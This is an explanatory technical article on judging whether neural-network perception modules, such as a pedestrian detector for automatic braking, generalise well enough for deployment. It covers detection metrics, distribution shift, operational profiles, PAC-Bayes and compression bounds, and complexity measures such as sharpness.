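# Measuring how well perception neural networks generalise, and deciding whether they are ready for deployment

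## What does it mean for a perception network to generalise?

A perception module is the part of a system that turns sensor data (camera images, lidar scans, radar returns) into objects, positions or labels for other parts to act on. It might detect a pedestrian ahead of a car or read the signs beside an aircraft taxiway. In most current systems, the module uses a neural network. Developers train the network by collecting examples with the right answers and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The network generalises to the extent that it is also right on inputs outside that collection. Whoever releases the module has to judge beforehand how often it will be right on the inputs it will receive in use, most of which do not exist yet.

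Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking. One camera behind the windscreen films the road. A network draws a box round every pedestrian in each image, and a separate controller brakes when a box lies in the car's path and a collision is imminent. The maker intends the system for paved town roads at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow or fog.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a pedestrian braking system that they built for a driving simulator and released with its complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They identified two hazards. If the network misses a pedestrian, the harm is very severe, though the driver can still brake. If it reports a pedestrian who is not there, the car brakes unnecessarily, which can also kill, and the driver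 has almost no chance to counteract it. The maker therefore cannot make the system safe simply by having the network report more pedestrians.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training data to set the network's parameters, the validation data to guide choices such as when to stop training and which of several candidate networks to keep, and the test data to measure the final network. They need a separate test set because, when they pick the best of fifty candidates by validation score, part of its lead comes from luck on those particular images, so the score tends to overstate how well that network performs on new ones. Borg and colleagues used the same division but called the sets development, internal test and verification data. The process they followed does not let the verification data influence training at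 all.

With these sets in hand the two basic quantities are easy to write down. Let $f$ be the trained network, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $\ell$ a loss, a number that says how bad a given output is. The generalisation error is the expected loss on inputs from a stated distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; $R_P(f)$ is then just the long-run share of wrong answers. The generalisation gap compares that with the average loss on the training data:

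$$\text{gap} = R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f, D_{\text{train}})$$

Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ exactly, because nobody knows $P$ exactly. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a study of a runway-sign detector for aircraft, uses the test error instead, provided that the test images represent the conditions of use. The estimated gap is then the test error minus the training error.

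A network can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. If the pedestrian detector misses 1% of people in the training images and 5% in the test images, its gap is 4 percentage points. A rival that misses 9% and 10% has a gap of only 1 point, but it is less suitable for a car because it misses twice as many people in the test images. The subscript $P$ is needed because a network's generalisation error is defined only for a specified distribution.

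### Scoring a detection

A classifier gives one label per image, and the label is right or wrong. A detector returns any number of boxes, so someone must first decide which boxes count as correct. The usual rule compares the network's box $b$ with the true box $g$ by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(b,g) = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap g)}{\text{area}(b \cup g)}$$

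A detection commonly counts as correct if the IoU between the predicted box and the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the network predicts a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.6 and the detection counts. If the predicted box is 15 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.45 and the box counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although a braking controller would probably have stopped the car with either box.

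Counting correct boxes (true positives, TP), false alarms (false positives, FP) and people without a matching box (false negatives, FN) gives the standard scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the network finds 950 of them while raising 190 false alarms, its recall is 95%, its miss rate 5% and its precision 83%. A false-alarm rate would also require a count of true negatives, but an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent. Borg and colleagues therefore limit the number of false alarms per image instead.

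All of these scores depend on a threshold that the developers choose. The network gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system ignores boxes below the threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of the pedestrians when every box counted and 10.8% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 did. The miss rate of a general-purpose detector not tuned for pedestrians rose from 5.9% to 62.0%. A miss rate is therefore of little use to a buyer without its threshold, and the low miss rates at a threshold of zero come from accepting even the boxes with the lowest confidence.

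To summarise a detector's performance in one number, researchers average over confidence thresholds. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and average precision is the mean height of that curve. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) gives a version that samples the curve at 41 evenly spaced levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes. Its lenient form uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) describes the strict form as an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Pedestrian benchmarks often use the log-average miss rate instead, which is computed from a plot of misses against false alarms per image.

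These averages are good for comparing designs. But the hypothetical car ships with one threshold, and mAP includes results from many thresholds the car will never use. The relevant measures for a release decision are the miss rate and the number of false alarms per image at the factory threshold.

### Three ways the road can depart from the data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. To identify what has changed, we can split the joint distribution into $P(x)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer for a given input.

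In a covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a person is still "person", but the pixels are unlike anything in the training set. Rain heavier than the designers expected, or a camera that has begun to blur, has the same effect.

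In concept shift, the reverse case, the correct answer changes even though the inputs can stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper from outside perception, links it to classes whose definition depends on a frame of reference. Some classes of road user fit this description. Suppose the annotators of the training images labelled people on electric scooters as pedestrians, and the maker then enters a market where the specification counts them as vehicles. The same image now has a different correct label, so the old test score partly measures agreement with a rule that no longer applies.

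The third kind is subpopulation shift, in which every group was present in training but the proportions differ. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, write the data as a mixture of domains $d$, each with its own distribution $P_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

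Only the weights $q_d$ change. For example, in the pedestrian results above, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found an average miss rate of 22.5% across eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The miss rate for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. Side views made up 31% of the sample. These figures imply that if a car met only side views, the average miss rate would rise to about 25.5%, even though no detector had got worse.

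These kinds of shift overlap. A change of mix also changes $P(x)$, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new domains, stresses that the causes of shift interact. The distinction is still useful because each kind requires a different response. After a change of mix, the maker can recompute the error from existing group results, provided each group had enough test images. New kinds of input require new measurements, and a changed relation between input and label requires new labels.

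Not every shift reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which accuracy falls, but they also list shifts that caused no such drop, including shifts across locations in object recognition for driving.

### From operating conditions to a probability of failure

The car's operational design domain (ODD) is the maker's description of where it may use its braking system (town roads, up to 60 km/h, day and night, dry or wet). Borg and colleagues wrote a far narrower ODD, covering rural single-lane asphalt in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. Safety claims hold only inside the ODD. Yet an input can lie inside the ODD and still be out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside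 the ODD of a car for the European market, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned to recognise that sign from only a handful of training images. For the invented car, a wheelchair user on a wet road at night could be such a case.

An ODD is a list of permitted conditions and contains no frequencies. Those come from the operational profile, which states how often each condition or input occurs in actual use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, put the profile straight into the definition of generalisation error:

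$$G = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

Here $f_N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ is the true answer, and $O_p(x)$ is the probability that the next input is $x$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. The sum is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong, which is the chance that it is wrong on the next input.

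That number corresponds to what safety engineers call the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. The industrial standard IEC 61508 uses this measure for equipment such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Zhao and colleagues treat the two as the same quantity. Pai proves the equivalence for two-class problems by showing that, under zero-one loss, the expectation in $R_P(f)$ reduces to the same sum. A safety calculation can therefore include a figure from machine learning alongside the failure rates of brakes and wiring.

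For example, suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night, and each encounter with a pedestrian counts as one input. A family car that has 90% of its encounters by day has a failure probability of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 3%. For a delivery van that has 60% of its encounters at night, the probability is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 8%. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give 7%, which is wrong for both vehicles.

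Zhao (2026) concludes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that identical software has different reliability for different users, citing an old study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Similarly, strange images on which the pedestrian detector fails are useful to the developers improving it, but the number of such images does not show how often the car will fail.

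The identity depends on several conditions that are hard to meet in perception. Zero-one loss counts a pedestrian missed at 80 metres the same as one missed at 8. The labels must be right. Estimating the probability from a simple count of failures also assumes that successive inputs are independent and that the profile stays constant. Consecutive camera images are far from independent. At ten images a second, the last four seconds before a collision contain 40 images of much the same scene, so a miss rate per image is not a failure probability per encounter. Definitions of "failure" also differ. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, reserve the word for a component that can no longer perform its function and call a wrong answer an error, whereas Pai counts every incorrect response as a failure, which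 is the definition the identity requires.

### What people call a generalisation metric

Generalisation can mean four different things. One is the error measured on other data, for example by collecting images in another city, labelling them and counting the network's misses.

Another is a generalisation bound, which comes from a proof. In the form that Kaindl and Kramer give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network $h$ in a family $H$ satisfies

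$$\text{Error}_{\text{true}}(h) \leq \text{Error}_{\text{emp}}(h) + f(H, D, \delta)$$

where $\text{Error}_{\text{emp}}$ is the error on the training data $D$ and the last term depends on how complex the family is.

A predictor of rank only orders several networks, without giving an error rate for any of them. It is usually a complexity measure, a quantity computed from a trained network and its training data that is meant to rise with the generalisation gap. The same formula can be used both to bound error and to rank networks. Kaindl and Kramer describe a bound whose values were off by orders of magnitude, although its ordering of networks correlated with their measured errors, and they suggest using such bounds to choose among candidates.

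Finally, a label-free accuracy estimate predicts the actual percentage of right answers on new images for which nobody has supplied the labels.

A method that does one of these jobs well may still fail at the next. For example, five candidate detectors might have true miss rates of 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20%. A method that predicts rank could order them perfectly, and a paper could correctly report a rank correlation of 1. If the maker can accept a miss rate of at most 5%, none of them is fit for release, but the ranking alone doesn't show this.

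A release decision is about whether one network, at one threshold and in one domain, meets a limit. For their simulated car, Borg and colleagues required a false negative rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres and at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. Under the 5% limit, the invented detector passes in the family car, at 3%, and fails in the delivery van, at 8%, although both vehicles carry the same network and stay inside the same ODD.

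## Can theory guarantee how a network will do on new data?

A generalisation bound would let the maker of the braking system check its 5% limit using only the training data. Researchers can compute valid bounds for large networks, but these are usually far above the networks' test error. The bounds also apply only to new data from the same distribution as the training data, and the images from a car in a new city may come from a different one.

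### Why counting parameters gives more than 100%

The simplest bound treats training as a choice from a finite family of networks $H$. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, state it as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every network $h$ in the family satisfies

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

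where $R$ is the generalisation error and $\hat{R}$ the training error. If a developer picked one network before looking at the data, its training error would be a fair estimate of its true error. But training searches the whole family for a network that fits, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits by luck. The term $\ln|H|$ allows for that luck.

The allowance is enormous for a modern network. Suppose a network has 471,000 parameters, each a 32-bit number, and is trained on 55,000 images. The family then has about 2 to the power of 15 million members, $\ln|H|$ is about 10.4 million, and the square root comes to 9.7. The bound on the error rate is therefore above 970%, which is correct but useless to the maker because no error rate can exceed 100%. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is no better than the error rate of random guessing.

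A more refined count, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that a family of networks can label in every possible way, but it doesn't help much. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters, so the bound is vacuous unless there are at least as many training examples as parameters. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, a network with 72 units in its first layer already has too many parameters to meet this condition.

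Another experiment by Dziugaite and Roy shows that better algebra cannot fix a bound that depends only on a network's design, its training error and the number of training examples. They trained a network on MNIST with the true labels and got a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 1.8%. When they trained the same design on random labels, the training error was still only 0.7%, but the test error was 50.8%, no better than a coin flip. The bound has nearly the same value for both networks. It must be at least 50% to hold for the network trained on random labels, so it is useless for the other one.

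### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the size of the family with a measure of how much the training data changed the network. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before looking at the data, the developer fixes a prior $Q_0$, a probability distribution over the network's weights, for example a bell curve around each random starting value. Training produces a posterior $Q$, for example a narrower bell curve around each trained value. Despite the names, the posterior need not follow from the prior by Bayes' rule. The bound applies to a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every input. In the form that Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, call the classic one, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every posterior satisfies

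$$L(Q) \leq \hat{L}_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

On the left is the generalisation error of the randomised network. $\hat{L}_S(Q)$ is its average error on the training set $S$.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) = \int \ln(dQ/dQ_0)\,dQ$, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero if training changed nothing, and large if the posterior concentrates on weights that were very unlikely under the prior. It is measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A wide posterior usually has a smaller divergence than a narrow one, so the bound is lower for a network whose weights can vary somewhat without raising the error.

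The bound divides the divergence by the sample size $n$, so the divergence's effect depends on the number of nats per training example. The confidence $1-\delta$ enters only through a logarithm, so raising it loosens the bound very little.

Suppose a network has a training error of 2% on 60,000 examples, a divergence of 3,000 nats and a required confidence of 95%. The logarithm is $\ln(2\sqrt{60{,}000}/0.05) = 9.2$, and the bound is

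$$0.02 + \sqrt{\frac{3{,}000 + 9.2}{120{,}000}} = 0.02 + 0.158 = 17.8\%$$

Raising the confidence to 99.9% would add about 0.01 percentage points. For comparison, a network that gets 2% of 10,000 held-out samples wrong has an error bound of roughly 3% at 95% confidence.

Some of the excess comes from the square root itself. The classic form is a simplification of a tighter inequality,

$$\text{kl}\big(\hat{L}_S(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \leq \frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

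where $\text{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is the divergence between two biased coins. Nobody has a formula for the largest $L(Q)$ that satisfies it, but a computer finds the value easily. In the example it is 9.9%. The same calculation shows what the 5% limit would take. With a training error of 2%, the divergence could be at most about 720 nats, or 130 bytes, for everything that the network has learned beyond its prior.

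### What brought the numbers down

The first useful results came from training networks to minimise the bound itself. Dziugaite and Roy started from an ordinary network trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, put a bell curve around each weight, and adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the bound. Wider curves raised the training error from almost zero to nearly 3% but lowered the divergence. For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, the bounds were between 16% and 22%, while bounds from held-out images were around 3%. The bound exceeded 100% for the network trained on random labels, so unlike a parameter count, it distinguishes training on true labels from training on random ones.

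Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used closer approximations to the coin inequality to train networks to classify all ten digits. With a prior centred on random weights, their best convolutional network (the usual type for images) had an error bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. They then trained the prior on half of the data and computed the bound on the other half. The bound fell to 1.55% and the test error to 1.04%.

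The same table gives the test error of the prior alone, which is also 1.04%, so almost all of the learning happened before the part of the process that the bound covers. Lotfi and colleagues show that as the divergence approaches zero, a bound with a trained prior turns into an ordinary bound from held-out data. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, agree that on harder tasks the method amounts to a more complicated train–test split, and leave it out of their study for that reason. Such a bound is valid, but it does not replace testing with a guarantee from theory.

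Lotfi and colleagues made the largest advance for priors that use no data, by compressing the network. A network that fits in a short file cannot have memorised much about its training examples. They write the weights as $\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers, and they train only $w$. They then round each number in $w$ to one of a few learned levels and encode the result so that common levels take fewer bits. The prior gives each network a probability that halves with every extra bit of description. The posterior is a single fixed network, so if its description takes $l$ bits, the divergence is at most $l\ln 2 + 2\ln l$. The bound therefore doesn't need randomised weights, which suits a car that ships with one set of weights, but it covers the compressed network and not the original.

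The table below lists the best bounds they report at 95% confidence. The datasets range from digits and small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) to photographs in 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Error of random guessing | Bound, prior without data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
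| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

"Non-vacuous" is a low standard. The ImageNet bound meets it by being below 99.9%, the error rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Starting from a network already trained on other images gives a tighter bound, because the description need only cover the changes to that network. This lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%.

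Smaller files alone will not close the gap. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first compression bounds for ImageNet and described them as "far from tight". Lotfi and colleagues cut the compressed size from that paper's 358 KB to 46.3 KB, but the bound fell only from 96.5% to about 94%. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a 46.3 KB file adds roughly 30 points to the bound in its square-root form, so most of the bound must come from the compressed network's errors on its training images.

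Recent work has improved the mathematics of these bounds more than their practical usefulness. García-Pérez and colleagues derive formulas that come closer to the exact solution of the coin inequality. In the worked example above, the exact solution is 9.9%. Their best formula gives 11.5%, while the formula behind the main training objective of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues gives 13.7%. Closer formulas mainly help training, because the final bound can always use the exact solution. García-Pérez and colleagues claim the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the 58.2% that Lotfi and colleagues had published three years earlier. They also acknowledge that the best PAC-Bayes bounds remain much weaker than estimates from a train–test split.

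*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses stability instead of a prior and posterior. If replacing one training example barely changes the trained network's loss on that example, the network does about as well on unseen examples as on its training examples, so the generalisation gap is small. Earlier work had to assume properties of the training procedure to bound this change, but Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute a bound using software verification. Throughout training, their program tracks an interval for every weight, wide enough to contain any value the weight could reach if someone replaced up to $k$ training examples. The range of losses over these intervals limits the effect of any such replacement, and a further theorem extends the result from the given training set to others from the same distribution.

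They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other computable bounds that are guaranteed to hold, on MNIST, ImageNet and classifiers attached to language models. The method has three weaknesses for release decisions. It bounds the expected gap, averaged over all the training sets the developers might have drawn, rather than the gap of the one network they are about to ship. The intervals widen with the depth of the network and the length of training, and the bound can become vacuous. One practical version also estimates the range of losses on a separate validation sample, which the developers could use to measure the error directly.

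### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound in a broad class can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. It builds on *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 networks. The 2023 paper cites that comparison as evidence that none of the published bounds among those measures is uniformly tight.

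Their argument covers bounds that use only the training set, the trained network and the family it came from. Suppose, for example, that only 1,000 images exist, that the family contains a network for every possible labelling of them, and that the trained network fits all 500 images in the training set. One possibility is that the developer would have shipped this network whatever the data, and it happens to be right on every image, so its error is zero. Another is that the true labels of the other 500 images are unrelated to the network's answers, so it gets about half of them wrong and its error over all 1,000 is about 25%.

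The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same number. A valid upper bound must be at least 25%, so it is at least 25 points too high if the network is perfect. Even an estimate that may err in either direction must be wrong by at least 12.5 points in one of the cases. Gastpar and colleagues prove the general version for any family whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples. These failures occur for about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in the proof.

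A bound can also take the training algorithm into account. This helps, but an algorithm that learns some kinds of task well must favour certain solutions. If the true function is a different one that agrees with a favoured solution on the training set, the algorithm returns the favoured solution with no sign of the error. Gastpar and colleagues analyse this problem for parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in a chosen part of the input is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the learned function is either perfect or wrong on half of them. For a version with 11 labels, they show that no estimate can be within 45 percentage points of the true error with a probability above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

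As Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge, how much this matters for real networks is open to dispute. The labels on images of street scenes, for example, are not arbitrary. The theorems allow bounds that are tight under a stated assumption about the data or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues ask theorists to state one. One can also argue that a bound need not be tight everywhere, since it is easy to check whether it is tight for a given network.

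Another reply is that a loose bound can still help designers choose between networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 networks with different settings on a tenth of MNIST and found that those with smaller error bounds tended to have lower test errors. But these bounds used trained priors, which made them close to a held-out test, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Lotfi and colleagues provide better evidence, because their priors used no data. On ordinary photographs, their bounds are correctly smaller for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones. This advantage disappears when the pixels are shuffled, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks exploit. However, the bounds are also smaller for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice, so a team that used them to choose the size of its pedestrian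 detector could well choose one that generalises worse.

### Where the proof needs the road to match the training data

The proof of the PAC-Bayes bound is short enough to show where the assumption enters. Fix one setting of the weights, $w$. Its training error is an average of $n$ independent losses, each with mean $L_P(w)$, the error on the distribution $P$ that produced the training data. Such an average seldom strays far from its mean. For samples of more than a few examples,

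$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\,n\,\text{kl}(\hat{L}_S(w)\,\|\,L_P(w))}\right] \leq 2\sqrt{n}$$

The developer chose the prior $Q_0$ without using the data, so the inequality still holds after averaging over weights drawn from it. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds $2\sqrt{n}/\delta$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. After taking logarithms, changing from the prior to the posterior adds $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$, and dividing by $n$ gives the bound.

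New data enter the proof only at the start, through $L_P(w)$. If the images on the road come from another distribution $P'$, the training losses still have mean $L_P(w)$, and the proof still gives a correct bound on the error under $P$, but it gives no bound on the error under $P'$. More training images from the old city would tighten the guarantee only for that city.

The same step also requires independent examples, and consecutive video frames are not independent. If the 60,000 examples in the worked calculation came from 600 clips, the effective sample size would be closer to 600. With 3,000 nats of divergence, the bound would then exceed 100%.

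To bound the error under $P'$, someone has to supply information about how $P'$ differs from $P$. For any loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_{P'}(f) \leq R_P(f) + \text{TV}(P, P')$$

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to any event. Take the detector that misses 3% of pedestrians in the family car, with 10% of encounters at night, and put it in the delivery van, with 60% at night. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.5 and the bound is 53%. The true figure is 8%.

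If the right answer for each input stays the same, the maker can bound the new error using the ratio $P'(x)/P(x)$, which is how much more often an input occurs in the new conditions. When this ratio never exceeds $W$, the new error is at most $W$ times the old one. Night encounters are six times as common for the van, so the bound is 6 × 3% = 18%. This assumes the maker knows that the old error is 3%. Starting instead from the PAC-Bayes figure of 9.9% gives 59%. If the training data contained no night images, the ratio would be infinite and there would be no bound.

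A less demanding method compares the network with some reference network $h$. Let $D_P(f,h)$ be the share of inputs from $P$ on which the two give different answers. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, and it follows that

$$R_{P'}(f) \leq R_P(f) + |D_{P'}(f,h) - D_P(f,h)| + R_P(h) + R_{P'}(h)$$

The maker can use unlabelled images of the new city to estimate the disagreement, but not the last term, which is the reference network's error in that city. In the electric-scooter example, where the two markets label the same image differently, no network is right in both, so the last two terms cannot both be small. The maker must either assume that some network does well in both places or label images from the new city. With those labels, it can measure the detector's miss rate there directly.

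## Can properties of a trained network show which one generalises better?

A team that has trained several pedestrian detectors may first want to know which will do best on new images. A complexity measure might show this even if the corresponding bound is vacuous. In a comparison of 2,187 networks, the best measure ranked them about as well as a test set of tens to hundreds of labelled images would. In a later study, every measure tested failed completely on some comparisons.

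### What the measures compute

Weight norms measure how large a network's weights are. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input, and the product of these factors over all layers is an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a small change in the image. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds up the products.

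The margin is the distance from an example to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) distinguishes three places to measure it. The input margin is the smallest change to the pixels that changes the answer, and the hidden margin is the equivalent distance in an internal layer. The output margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. If a classifier gives "pedestrian" 4.1 and "cyclist" 3.3 for an image of a pedestrian, the output margin is 0.8. A network with large margins should be less sensitive to small differences between training images and new ones.

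Sharpness is how fast the training loss $L$ rises when someone perturbs the weights $w$. In its worst-case form it is the largest rise within a distance $\rho$ of the trained weights:

$$S_\rho(w) = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \leq \rho}\,\big[L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)\big]$$

A network with low sharpness sits in a flat region of the loss. The PAC-Bayes bound also favours such networks.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in separate directions, so researchers use the largest eigenvalue, or the sum of all the eigenvalues (the trace), as a measure of sharpness.

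### How to test a measure

The standard test is to train many networks, compute the measure for each, find the true gap with a labelled test set, and compare the two orderings. Kendall's tau does this by looking at every pair of networks. A pair is concordant if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and discordant if it has the smaller one. For $n$ networks without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

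Suppose the maker of the braking system trains four detectors. Two are deep and two are shallow, and one of each pair uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

| Detector | Design | Sharpness | Gap in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | deep, dropout | 0.5 | 2 points |
| B | deep, no dropout | 0.2 | 4 points |
| C | shallow, dropout | 1.4 | 5 points |
| D | shallow, no dropout | 0.9 | 8 points |

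Of the six pairs, the four that compare a deep detector with a shallow one are concordant. The other two, A–B and C–D, are discordant because dropout lowers the gap but raises the sharpness. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, so sharpness orders two thirds of the pairs correctly.

Even that overstates how useful sharpness is here. Depth affects both the sharpness and the gap, so sharpness may only reveal which detectors are deep, which the team already knows. To control for this, Jiang and colleagues compute tau only among networks that differ in a single hyperparameter (a setting the developer chooses before training, such as depth). They average the results for each hyperparameter, then average over hyperparameters to get a number called $\Psi$. In the example, tau is 1 for the pairs that differ only in depth (A–C and B–D) and −1 for those that differ only in dropout, so $\Psi$ is 0. In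 their data, a measure based on each network's depth and otherwise random would have a tau of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

They also stopped training each network at about the same training loss. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap.

### What 2,187 networks showed

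For their main analysis, Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a network for every combination on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows some of the results. For comparison, it includes two noisy measurements of the true gap, which they made by adding random errors with standard deviations of 2 and 5 percentage points.

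| Measure | Tau | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| True gap with 2-point noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap with 5-point noise | 0.438 | 0.256 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

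The best measure orders about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. The spectral bound orders about 23% correctly, so a team that followed it would usually pick the worse network. Choosing the network with fewer parameters would also tend to pick the worse one, because larger networks tended to have smaller gaps.

The noisy measurements allow a comparison between these results and ordinary testing. If a network gets 20% of new images wrong, an error estimate from 64 labelled test images has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an estimate from 400 has a standard error of 2. By tau, the best sharpness measure does slightly better than testing each network on 64 images and clearly worse than testing it on 400. By $\Psi$, it does slightly better than testing on 400. Both numbers of images are small for a company that already labels thousands of street scenes.

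Jiang and colleagues also asked how much a measure adds for someone who already knows the hyperparameters. Their score, conditional mutual information, is the fraction by which knowing the measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap. They accounted for up to two hyperparameters at a time and took the lowest result. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054, meaning it removed about 5% of the uncertainty. The score ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order can score well, and the spectral bound outscored every other norm.

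### From averages to the worst case

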